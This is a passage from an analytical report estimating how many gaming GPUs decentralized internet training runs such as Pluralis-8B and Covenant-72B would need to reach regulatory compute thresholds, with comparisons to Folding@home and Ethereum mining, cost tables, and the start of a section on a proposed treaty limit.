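Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens per second, more than eight times Node-0's ceiling. Of its seven stages, the first and last ran only on Pluralis's cards, which had data-center connections. The five middle stages each had about twelve contributor cards and four from Pluralis, so contributors' cards can be compared with Pluralis's own.

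| | Middle stages | First and last stages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time the GPU was busy | 42–50% | 81–87% |
| Utilization | 19–22% | 36–39% |

The two rows differ by a factor of nearly two, almost entirely because of time spent waiting. Some of that waiting was deliberate. Pluralis put more cards in the middle stages than those stages needed, so that departures wouldn't hold up the rest of the pipeline. A bigger run would need spare capacity for the same reason, so 20% is a fair planning figure.

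For an RTX 4090, 20% of peak is 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The contributors' own work records point to nearly the same speed. Their cards averaged about 80 texts a minute, each with 4,096 tokens, and a middle stage takes about 6 billion FLOP per token:

80 ÷ 60 × 4,096 × (6 × 10^9) ≈ 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

This second estimate averages over several types of card, some faster than an RTX 4090, so the close agreement is partly luck.

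How much the internet slows training depends on the comparison. On its public dashboard, Pluralis uses as a baseline a centralized H100 cluster with 40% utilization, the same as the cautious rate. Compared with that baseline, the internet halves the speed. Compared with the 102 to 116 teraFLOPS that Sun and colleagues measured on 64 RTX 4090s in one cluster, the loss is about two thirds. An RTX 5090 at 20% of its BF16 peak does 42 teraFLOPS, a fifth of its speed in the Puro-2B run, though much of that gap comes from Puro-2B's use of FP8.

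Avraham and colleagues give a more favorable figure, 63% of the H100 baseline's efficiency. This figure covers the whole pipeline, including the first and last stages, which held 30% of the computing power and had no home connections.

Network delay affected training speed more than bandwidth did. Pluralis required at least 200 Mbps, and above that level faster connections made no difference. Cards with the shortest network delays completed 98 batches a minute, compared with 58 for those with the longest. The two groups also had different hardware, so delay explains only part of the difference. More powerful cards did not always complete more batches. The L40S averaged 108 batches a minute, while the newer RTX PRO 6000 averaged 95, despite a peak speed about 40% higher.

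### Card counts for 10^24 and 10^25

The table restates the counts using 20% of BF16 peak for cards connected over the internet. The rows for a single building use the cautious rate and the measured FP8 rate.

| | 10^24, 100 days | 10^24, one year | 10^25, 100 days | 10^25, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, one building | 1,750 | 480 | 17,500 | 4,800 |
| RTX 4090, internet | 3,500 | 960 | 35,000 | 9,600 |
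| RTX 5090, one building, FP8 | 580 | 160 | 5,800 | 1,600 |
| RTX 5090, internet, BF16 | 2,800 | 760 | 28,000 | 7,600 |

These figures are for cards online at any one time, so the number of participants would have to be larger. At its actual pace, Pluralis-8B would have needed about three and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP and 36 years to reach 10^25.

Of the card counts for training over the internet, the one for a year-long run to 10^24 FLOP is the least speculative. At 20 tokens per parameter, that run would train a model with about 90 billion parameters. If the model had 80 layers and each card held one layer, 960 cards would provide 12 copies of each layer, fewer than the 16 copies that Pluralis-8B kept in its largest stages. But nobody has run Pluralis's system with anything close to 80 stages or a model of that size.

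A run to 10^25 FLOP in 100 days goes far beyond the evidence. Its 35,000 cards, spread over 90 stages, would hold nearly 400 copies of each layer. Avraham and colleagues would not use more than 16 copies in the last stage, even though that stage was holding up the run, because they feared that more copies would drift apart and slow the model's learning.

The number of texts that can usefully be in progress at once is also limited. Pluralis-8B kept 745 in progress for its 100 or so cards, about seven per card, to cover the network delays. At that ratio, 35,000 cards would need 245,000 texts, more than 60 times the 3,900 in a batch of 16 million tokens. The parameters would change dozens of times before a text finished, so its corrections would be based on an outdated version of the model. Lower delays or much bigger batches would reduce this mismatch, but the multiplication in the table does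 not account for it, so the 35,000 is best read as a lower bound for this method.

Pluralis-8B is also imperfect evidence about home computers. The median contributor machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory and a 703 Mbps download speed, which suggests that many were servers. Over the whole run, 55% of the machines had RTX 4090s or RTX 5090s, and most of the rest had professional or data-center cards. Pluralis estimated that a contributor might need to send and receive at least 113 Mbps in the worst case. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical home upload speeds at around 60 Mbps. Node-0 accepted slower connections, but its throughput was far lower.

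Epoch AI expects that good engineering can overcome unreliable and mismatched hardware. The 2026 run supports that view for about 100 cards. When many contributors left at once around update 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered without intervention. Pluralis checks that participants run unmodified software, but its *Overview* leaves defenses against deliberate sabotage by participants to future work. A network of 35,000 strangers' cards would also need those defenses.

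## Covenant-72B: a large internet training run counted in gaming cards

Covenant-72B used about 18 times as much training compute as Pluralis-8B, and its participants had no need to trust one another. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how Covenant AI, a company that builds on a blockchain network called Bittensor, trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. The six-operations rule gives

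6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The total is nearly half of the proposed treaty's threshold of 10^24 FLOP and about a twentieth of the EU's 10^25. It is well above the European Commission's 10^23 guideline for general-purpose models.

Covenant AI expected each participant in the Covenant-72B run to bring at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which are made for data centers rather than gaming. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but no more than 20 did so at a time, and the average was 16.9. If each participant brought the minimum, about 135 chips were contributing at a time on average.

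### Earlier and later internet runs

The company Prime Intellect and its partners trained an earlier model over the internet, the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, in 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes up to 112 H100s on three continents, supplied by 30 providers. The run used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, an eighth of Covenant-72B's total. Prime Intellect chose who could join.

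No larger internet run appears to have finished by early December 2026. Pluralis-8B came later but was far smaller. Between June and August 2026, a different group produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* on the same part of the Bittensor network as Covenant-72B. Participants competed by taking turns to improve the best version so far, so it didn't use a bigger pool of hardware. In April, after Covenant AI's team had left, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported a plan to train a trillion-parameter model. At 20 tokens per parameter, an ordinary model of that size would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 250 times Covenant-72B's total.

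### Benchmark results

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two other models trained over the internet and two models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short text. The last column converts each run's compute into RTX 4090s at the cautious rate.

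| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | RTX 4090s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 | 105 |
| Psyche Consilience | internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 | 500 |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 | 840 |
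| LLM360 K2 | cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 960 |
| Llama 2 70B | cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 | 1,470 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches Meta's Llama 2 70B with a little over half the compute, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to filter training text much better. Covenant AI also ended training with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality data, about a quarter of it instructions and answers. In an earlier evaluation, probably from before that last phase, the model scored only 61.1 on MMLU, below both cluster-trained models. The results show that an internet run can produce a sound model of this size, but not how much training over the internet hurt its performance. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 and might find old-fashioned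 in 2026.

### DiLoCo: many steps between exchanges

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, is a form of data parallelism in which participants exchange corrections only rarely, not after every batch. A round has four steps:

1. All participants start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each trains its own copy on different text for a fixed number of batches, without contacting the others, and ends with slightly different parameters, θ_r.
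3. Each calculates the total change, θ − θ_r, and sends it to the others.
4. Everyone subtracts the average change from θ and starts the next round from the result.

DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries some of each round's movement into the next. The INTELLECT-1 run exchanged changes every 100 batches, and the Covenant-72B run every 30.

The change still has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Jaghouar and colleagues stored each number in 8 bits instead of 32, which together with the 100 batches cut traffic 400-fold. Covenant AI used SparseLoCo, which goes further by sending only the largest changes. The method divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and picks the 64 that changed most in each. A value takes 2 bits and its position in the block takes 12, so a block needs

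64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072,

a 146-fold saving. The participant keeps what it didn't send and adds 95% of it to the next round's changes. A small change that keeps recurring therefore builds up until it is large enough to send.

Discarding 98% of the numbers raises the loss surprisingly little. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, trained 512-million-parameter models with eight participants who exchanged changes every 15 batches. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69 and DiLoCo reached 2.76. SparseLoCo reached 2.74 when sending 1.6% of the numbers and 2.70 when sending 3.1%. Sarfi and colleagues think the unsent remainder serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum. The choice of numbers matters a great deal, since sending a random 3.1% gave a loss of 2.98.

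### From 5,000 years to 14 months

Epoch AI estimated how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, if participants with 60 Mbps connections exchanged everything after every batch. With 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, there are about 235,000 exchanges. In each one, the numbers have to go out and come back:

2 × (6.71 × 10^11) × 32 bits ÷ (6 × 10^7 bits per second) ≈ 7.2 × 10^5 seconds, or 8.3 days.

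That makes about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. The savings multiply:

| Method | Traffic reduced by | Time spent sending |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every batch | 1 | 5,300 years |
| DiLoCo, every 30 batches | 30 | 180 years |
| INTELLECT-1's settings (every 100 batches, 8 bits) | 400 | 13 years |
| Covenant-72B's settings (every 30 batches, SparseLoCo) | 4,380 | 1.2 years |

Combining SparseLoCo with much less frequent exchanges would save less than the two savings multiplied together. Sarfi and colleagues found that the more batches participants train on alone between exchanges, the more numbers they have to send to keep the loss down. At 250 batches, sending 25% to 50% of the numbers gave the best results.

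Participants can also keep training while data is in transit. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into parts and exchanges one part at a time in the background. Sarfi and colleagues combined this with SparseLoCo on a 1-billion-parameter model divided into three parts, which cut peak traffic to a third without raising the loss. Google is still developing the approach, most recently in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Large companies have their own reasons to want it, such as using older hardware and continuing to train through breakdowns.

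The 1.2-year figure still understates the download, because Epoch AI's arithmetic has each participant receive only one set of numbers. In Covenant-72B's system, each participant downloads every other participant's update separately, which for 20 participants means 19 downloads each.

The reported network speeds are hard to reconcile with the reported exchange time. Lidin and colleagues state that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, with each participant downloading at no more than 500 megabits per second and uploading at no more than 110. With 146-fold compression, one update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes, so the updates from the other 19 participants total 37 gigabytes. Downloading them at 500 megabits per second takes ten minutes. To finish in 70 seconds, a participant would need about 4.3 gigabits per second, more than eight times the stated limit. The limits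 may really be in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times higher and mean that the participants had data-center connections.

On a connection with 60 Mbps up and 500 Mbps down, each exchange would take over 14 minutes. Participants trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, so they would spend about 58% of their time computing.

### Computing 94.5% of the time, at about 24% utilization

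Participants trained for 20 minutes between 70-second exchanges, so they spent 94.5% of the time training. For INTELLECT-1, the share was 83% across continents and 96% within the United States. Both reports call this share "compute utilization", which is easy to mistake for model FLOPs utilization.

Covenant-72B's model FLOPs utilization follows from its settings. In each 20-minute window, a participant processed 30 batches of 192 texts, each with 2,048 tokens, or 11.8 million tokens in all:

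(1.18 × 10^7) × 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) ÷ 1,200 seconds ÷ 8 chips ≈ 5.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip.

That is 24% of the B200's BF16 peak of 2,250 teraFLOPS, compared with the 36% to 41% that Jaghouar and colleagues measured on H100s. The calculation leaves out the time spent on network exchanges, so they don't explain the gap. Faster participants may have had to wait for the fixed window to end.

Twenty such participants would together reach about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, including the pauses. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the network's effective speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than the BF16 peak of 160 B200s. The lower figure is safer for judging how much computing power internet projects have gathered.

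### Checking strangers' work

Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware join, so it needed a defense against participants who sent useless or harmful updates. Its software, Gauntlet, applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether the loss on a small sample of text falls. Participants earn rewards on the blockchain according to their scores. To catch people who copy someone else's update, Gauntlet also checks whether an update improves the model more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, as it should if the participant did the work. The system also scales down unusually large updates so that no single one can dominate the average.

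An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but only 16.9 of those updates went into the model. Some of the rest failed the checks, and some came from spare participants that Covenant AI kept ready in case others dropped out.

### Why 840 single cards couldn't have joined

About 840 RTX 4090s at the cautious rate, or about 280 RTX 5090s at the measured FP8 rate, would supply Covenant-72B's training compute in 100 days, and either set of cards could fit in a single well-equipped room.

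But 840 people with one card each couldn't have trained the model this way, because every participant needs a full copy of it. At 16 bytes per parameter, a copy takes 1.15 terabytes, which fits in the combined memory of eight B200s but would fill 48 RTX 4090s. The 48 cards would also need a fast local network, because they would exchange data during every batch.

Offloading could put most of the copy in a computer's main memory, but the card would still be too slow. At the cautious rate, an RTX 4090 can train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 180,000 tokens in 20 minutes. Split over 30 batches, those tokens make three texts per batch instead of 192, so each step would use very little data. The card would need more than 21 hours per round to do a participant's full share.

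Matching one participant's speed takes about 64 RTX 4090s, the size of the cluster that Sun and colleagues tested. A Covenant-style run on gaming cards would therefore join perhaps 20 such clusters, each drawing about 40 kilowatts. People with single cards would need to split a copy of the model between them, as in Pluralis's pipeline. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) takes a step toward combining the two approaches by applying SparseLoCo separately to each stage of a model.

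### The cost of more participants

While participants train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging many diverging copies gives a worse model than training one on all the text. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this effect at Google in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, using up to eight copies that exchanged changes every 30 batches. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a 35-million-parameter model, but only 1.1% higher for a 2.4-billion-parameter model.

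Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. In these experiments, the loss from ordinary training fell in proportion to parameters^−0.0953. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so

extra compute needed = (loss ratio)^(2 ÷ 0.0953).

By this formula, the smallest model would have needed 2.2 times as much compute to make up for the split into eight copies, and the 2.4-billion-parameter model about 1.26 times. Epoch AI reads the same paper as showing a 1.5-fold loss at eight participants. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the loss at 10,000 is

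1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) = 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6.

Epoch AI calls this extension naive, and it could be wrong in either direction. The loss shrank as models grew, so a model with hundreds of billions of parameters might suffer less. But Sarfi and colleagues went up to 32 participants and saw the loss rise faster than the extension predicts. Their 512-million-parameter models reached 2.69 with ordinary training and these losses with the two internet methods:

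| | 8 participants | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, every 15 batches | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.82 |
| SparseLoCo, every 15 batches | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| DiLoCo, every 50 batches | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo, every 50 batches | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |

The formula comes from a different group's models, so applying it to these results gives only rough estimates. For 32 participants, it gives a 1.9-fold loss for SparseLoCo with frequent exchanges and a sixfold loss for DiLoCo with rare ones. A small model with poor settings could therefore reach a sixfold loss with far fewer participants than the 10,000 at which Epoch AI expects it.

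### Nominal and effective compute at 10^25

Nominal compute is the number of operations a run performs, while effective compute is the number that ordinary training in one building would need to produce an equally good model. For the EU's threshold, the table uses Epoch AI's extension and assumes 100-day runs at the cautious rate.

| Copies trained separately | Loss factor | Effective compute of a 10^25 run | RTX 4090s needed to match a 10^25 run in one building |
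|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10^25 | 17,500 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 26,000 |
| 275 | 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 52,000 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 105,000 |

The number of copies matters here, regardless of how many people share each one. One copy of a well-proportioned model at 10^25 fills about 190 RTX 4090s. The third row meets that requirement, because 275 copies of 190 cards each come to about 52,000 cards. The last row has only ten cards per copy, far too few without heavy offloading. If each of 10,000 participants kept a full copy on their cards, they would need 1.9 million RTX 4090s in total, so memory would limit a group of gaming-card owners long before the sixfold loss did.

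Reaching the legal threshold takes 17,500 cards in every row because the laws count every operation in full, even one from which the model learns little. Time spent waiting for the network does increase the number of cards or days needed, since a waiting card performs no operations. A regulator estimating how many cards it takes to cross a threshold should therefore include waiting time and leave out the loss from averaging. That loss belongs in an estimate of how capable the resulting model would be.

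Psyche Consilience shows how far the two measures can diverge. Its nominal compute is nearly five times that of INTELLECT-1, which puts it closer to the EU's threshold, yet it scored lower on all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues ran. Its developers used a different training method and different data, so averaging can't explain the gap, but a count of operations doesn't reflect the difference in performance, whatever its cause.

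A rule based on training compute should state whether the computation behind rejected updates counts. If the participants whose updates Gauntlet left out of Covenant-72B did as much computation as the rest, the whole network performed about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 44% more than the 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP that went into the model. For a run close to a threshold, that difference could decide whether the model is covered.

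## Folding@home and Ethereum mining: how many cards have been pooled before

The internet training runs of 2026 used far fewer chips than it would take to reach the thresholds. Pluralis-8B had about 100 cards working at a time, and Covenant-72B had about 135 data-center chips. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take 17,500 RTX 4090s in one building or at least 35,000 connected over the internet, and 10^26 would take ten times as many.

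People have pooled home and hobbyist hardware on that scale before. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, ran on about 280,000 graphics cards in 2020. Ethereum mining, which paid owners in cryptocurrency, used perhaps 20 million in 2022. Neither pool trained a language model, and both did work that is much easier to divide among separate machines than training is.

### What Folding@home's record speed measured

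Folding@home has handed out simulations to volunteers' computers since 2000. When it turned to the COVID-19 virus in early 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months. That April its reported speed peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at this speed would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold.

The reported speed is in "x86-equivalent" operations, the number an ordinary PC processor would have needed for the same work. According to Folding@home's FAQ page *FLOPS*, an exponential counts as one operation on a graphics card but 20 on an x86 processor. Such functions make up perhaps a tenth of the instructions, so the x86 figure is about twice the native one. AnandTech's table of the project's statistics for March 25, 2020 lists 1.55 × 10^18 x86 FLOP/s and 7.7 × 10^17 native FLOP/s. Training consists mostly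 of multiplications and additions, so the native figure is the one to compare with a training-compute threshold.

The project's website also counted any device that had returned work in the previous 50 days, including some that had since left. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, used a three-day window instead. They counted about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores, and put the peak at 1.01 × 10^18 x86 FLOP/s. Even this isn't a measured speed. They multiplied the number of devices by an assumed speed for each, which for a GPU was 1.672 × 10^12 native FLOP/s, a third of what a good gaming card from 2014 can do. In native operations, the total is

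280,000 × (1.672 × 10^12) + 4.8 million × (1.27 × 10^10) ≈ 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The table adjusts both speeds for two losses in training over the internet. One is an assumed halving of speed from waiting for the network, roughly as in Pluralis-8B. The other is Epoch AI's sixfold loss from averaging 10,000 separately trained copies.

| Over 100 days | From the website's speed | From the three-day count |
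|---|---|---|
| x86-equivalent FLOP | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Native FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| After waiting for the network | 5.2 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Effective compute after averaging | 9 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^23 |

The third row is the one that would count under a law, and it is below 10^25 in both columns. The last row is close to Covenant-72B's total.

But these are the speeds of old cards doing 32-bit arithmetic, and the same number of volunteers would have much faster ones today. If 280,000 people joined with mid-range cards a third as fast as an RTX 4090, each running at the 20% utilization of Pluralis-8B's contributors, they would together reach about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. This is close to Epoch AI's figure only by coincidence. The estimate also assumes that software could keep 280,000 cards busy on one model, even though a batch of 16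 million tokens contains only 3,900 texts.

### Why proteins divide and training doesn't

A protein simulation calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms forward by a few millionths of a billionth of a second, and repeats. Each step depends on the one before, so a single long simulation is as hard to divide as a training run. Folding@home's researchers instead run many short simulations from different starting shapes and combine the results into a statistical map of the shapes a protein takes and how often it moves between them. Many short simulations can replace one long one because the map consists of probabilities.

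The short simulations are independent of one another. A volunteer's computer contacts the project's servers only to collect a job and to return the result, tens of minutes to a few days later. If the result never arrives, the servers can give the job to someone else.

The whole Folding@home network returned about 6 terabytes an hour in April 2020, according to the project's director, quoted in TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined*. That averages about 48 kilobits per second for each of 280,000 GPUs. Pluralis estimated that its contributors might need 113 megabits per second, more than 2,000 times as much.

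Memory wasn't an obstacle for Folding@home either. The largest system that Zimmerman and colleagues simulated had about 450,000 atoms, whose positions and velocities take up 11 megabytes. By comparison, training a 290-billion-parameter model requires 4.6 terabytes.

In training, every batch starts from the parameters that the previous batch produced. Puro-2B's run had about 220,000 batches in sequence. Some of the protein work also ran in rounds, with each round's results used to choose where the next simulations started, but it took only 6 to 22 rounds per protein. If 280,000 people each trained a model on their own small share of the text, each model would be poor. Averaging the models helps only if the participants keep returning to a common set of parameters, which requires communication.

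Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* reproduces an announcement in which the project drew a similar distinction. Folding@home said it ran long calculations in small chunks, whereas Summit, then the fastest supercomputer, ran short calculations on thousands of GPUs at once. Training a large model is much more like Summit's work.

### Ethereum's 20 million cards

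Until September 15, 2022, people could use graphics cards to mine Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin. Miners competed to guess a number that solved a puzzle, and the winner added the next batch of transactions to the network's ledger and collected a reward. Each guess is a hash, and the number of guesses per second is the hash rate. Mining ended when the network switched to a system that doesn't need it, a change known as the Merge.

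Nobody counted the cards, but we can work out the total hash rate from the difficulty of the puzzles. CryptoNewz's *Post Merge* (2022) gives 1.06 × 10^15 guesses per second for May 2022. The source is weak, but the figure is plausible because Neumueller's *Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin* gives a similar one, 9.06 × 10^14, for a week before the Merge.

The number of cards depends on how fast a typical one was. An RTX 3080, among the fastest cards of its generation, made about 95 million guesses per second, so a network made up only of RTX 3080s would have had 11 million. Most miners had slower cards. McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, collected thousands of benchmarks and found that the median card drew 109 watts while mining. Typical hardware made about 0.48 million guesses per second per watt by the end, which gives

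- 109 × 0.48 million ≈ 52 million guesses per second per card
- 1.06 × 10^15 ÷ (5.2 × 10^7) ≈ 20 million cards.

Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) also suggests about 20 million cards, based on the lower hash rate just before the Merge and a mix of slower and older cards. McDonald estimates that total power peaked at 3.3 gigawatts on May 13, 2022, with a range of 2.3 to 4.6. Excluding losses in power supplies, cooling and the grid, the cards drew about 2.5 gigawatts, enough for 23 million cards at 109 watts each. The two calculations both use the 109-watt figure, so they aren't independent. Some miners used custom chips, which would make the number of graphics cards lower.

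Even 11 million is more than 60 times the 175,000 cards needed for 10^26, but few of those cards belonged to gamers with a single card. McDonald examined about 70,000 active computers in one mining pool in late 2021. Computers about as fast as a single card made up 31% of the total but only 3% of the hash rate. Those with roughly six cards or more supplied 74% of the hash rate. If that pool was typical, single-card owners contributed perhaps 600,000 cards. The mining company Hut 8 spent $30 million in 2021 on an estimated 20,000 to 60,000 GPUs, more than the 17,500 cards needed for 10^25. These were apparently models that NVIDIA made for mining.

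The pool also survived China's ban on mining in May 2021. Ethereum's hash rate fell by 25% after the ban, but by the end of the year it was well above its earlier peak. Bitcoin's hash rate fell by 71%. Neumueller thinks Ethereum mining was probably less concentrated in China.

### Why mining needed so little from the network

A miner's computer received a short description of the puzzle, tried billions of numbers and reported back only when it found one that worked. No card needed another card's result. A home internet connection could therefore serve a whole rack of cards.

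To mine Ethereum, each card had to hold a file in memory that was about 5 gigabytes by 2022, which the card could generate by itself. A card with less memory than this could no longer mine, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's methodology. The memory requirement was the same for every card and didn't grow with the size of the network.

Each guess in Ethereum mining read about 8 kilobytes from a file in the card's memory, so a card's hash rate (guesses per second) depended mainly on how quickly it could read that memory. An RTX 3080 reads 760 gigabytes per second, enough for 93 million guesses per second, which is almost exactly its actual hash rate. Hashing uses hardly any floating-point arithmetic, so hash rates can't be converted directly into training speed, and only the number of cards is useful for the comparison with training.

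Many of those cards would also have been poor at training. McDonald cites November 2021 statistics from the mining software HiveOS, in which a third of the AMD cards were 8-gigabyte RX 580s and 17% of the NVIDIA cards were RTX 3070s, which also have 8 gigabytes of memory. Node-0 required at least 16 gigabytes. Mining computers also commonly connected each card through a single PCIe lane, which provides a fraction of the normal bandwidth, because mining needed no more.

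### What it would cost to pay the owners

Mining shows that GPU owners respond to pay. In the days before the Merge, an RTX 3090 earned about $2.80 a day and used $0.80 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Tom's Hardware. After the Merge ended Ethereum mining, some owners switched to smaller cryptocurrencies, but the influx of miners caused rewards there to collapse. Neumueller found that by March 2023 nearly 80% of the combined hash rate of Ethereum and four alternatives had disappeared.

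A computer running an RTX 4090 at full power uses 13.2 kilowatt-hours a day, allowing 100 watts for everything but the card. Household electricity costs somewhat less than 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour on average in the United States and around 30 in the European Union, though prices vary a lot. The owner of the RTX 3090 kept about $2 a day after paying for the card's electricity, so the table uses $2 as the margin.

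*Puro-2B* estimated the rental price of an RTX 5090 at $0.31 an hour. *Asuka-FM* (2026), which describes an image generator trained on a single RTX 4090, puts the cost of 161.2 hours at $53.20, or $0.33 an hour. The training ran on a university's workstations, so this figure also looks like an estimate rather than an amount paid.

| Cost of a 100-day run | Per card per day | 17,500 cards | 175,000 cards |
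|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at 20 cents | $2.64 | $4.6 million | $46 million |
| Electricity at 30 cents | $3.96 | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| Electricity at 20 cents, plus $2 | $4.64 | $8.1 million | $81 million |
| Electricity at 30 cents, plus $2 | $5.96 | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| Rent at $0.33 an hour | $7.92 | $13.9 million | $139 million |

Training over the internet on gamers' home cards costs more than renting cards in one building, even though gamers have already bought their cards and may not charge for wear. At half the speed of cards in one building, home cards would have to number 35,000 instead of 17,500 to reach 10^25 FLOP, and paying their owners would cost $16 million to $21 million. For 10^26 FLOP, the cost would be $160 million to $210 million. Cards that spend half their time waiting would use less electricity than these figures assume, but the total margin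 paid to owners would still double.

A project can recruit GPU owners without paying them cash. Folding@home's volunteers covered their own electricity, Covenant AI paid in cryptocurrency, and Avraham and colleagues want contributors to own the finished model collectively. Tokens and shared ownership of a model cost the organizer less up front than cash, but GPU owners have to believe they will be worth something.

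### Epoch AI's forecast and the year since

In December 2025, Epoch AI forecast that training over the internet would keep growing quickly but would not catch up with frontier training this decade. The compute of the largest internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute grew fivefold a year. Internet runs were still about a thousand times smaller, so they would take about five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued.

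For that to happen, internet runs would have to become about 14 million (20^5.5) times as large. Epoch AI doubts that anyone could gather so much hardware. Companies own about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, some of them idle, so in theory there is plenty, but a decentralized project could reach only a fraction. To estimate that fraction, Epoch AI looked at how much hardware earlier decentralized networks attracted.

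Folding@home is at the low end of Epoch AI's range and Bitcoin is at the high end. Epoch AI multiplied Bitcoin's hash rate by one mining company's cost of adding capacity, and estimated that the network's equipment cost about $30 billion. For that money, a developer could build a one-gigawatt AI data center and train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models, so the comparison only shows how much money a decentralized network can attract. Ethereum is a closer precedent for gaming cards. Hashrate Index, a mining-industry firm, valued Ethereum's GPUs at $7.19 billion, about a quarter of the Bitcoin figure. At the same compute per dollar, that would pay for about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still above California's and New York's threshold.

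From these precedents, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. The lower end depends on how large today's networks are. Folding@home's reported peak is 30 times the speed implied by Covenant-72B's settings, but less than three times the 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s that Epoch AI gives for Covenant-72B's network.

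Epoch AI writes that the fast growth could last another three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8 years. This strengthens its conclusion that internet training won't catch up, because the growth would reach its limit well before the two trends met.

So far, growth in 2026 has been much slower than 20-fold. The largest run on Epoch AI's list was Psyche Consilience, at 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the six-operations rule, so the trend pointed to about 6 × 10^24 by the end of 2026. The largest run known to have finished is Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, only 1.7 times as much. It was already under way when Epoch AI wrote. One year is a short test, and a single big run could restore the trend. The trillion-parameter model planned on Covenant-72B's old network would use far more compute than Covenant-72B did. But if frontier training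 kept growing fivefold a year, the gap has widened from about a thousandfold to about three thousandfold.

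## A proposed treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP and registration at 16 H100s

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, used almost half that much, though internet training is still far behind the leading companies. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead the treaty and press other countries to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

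### Three limits on training

The draft treaty has three limits:

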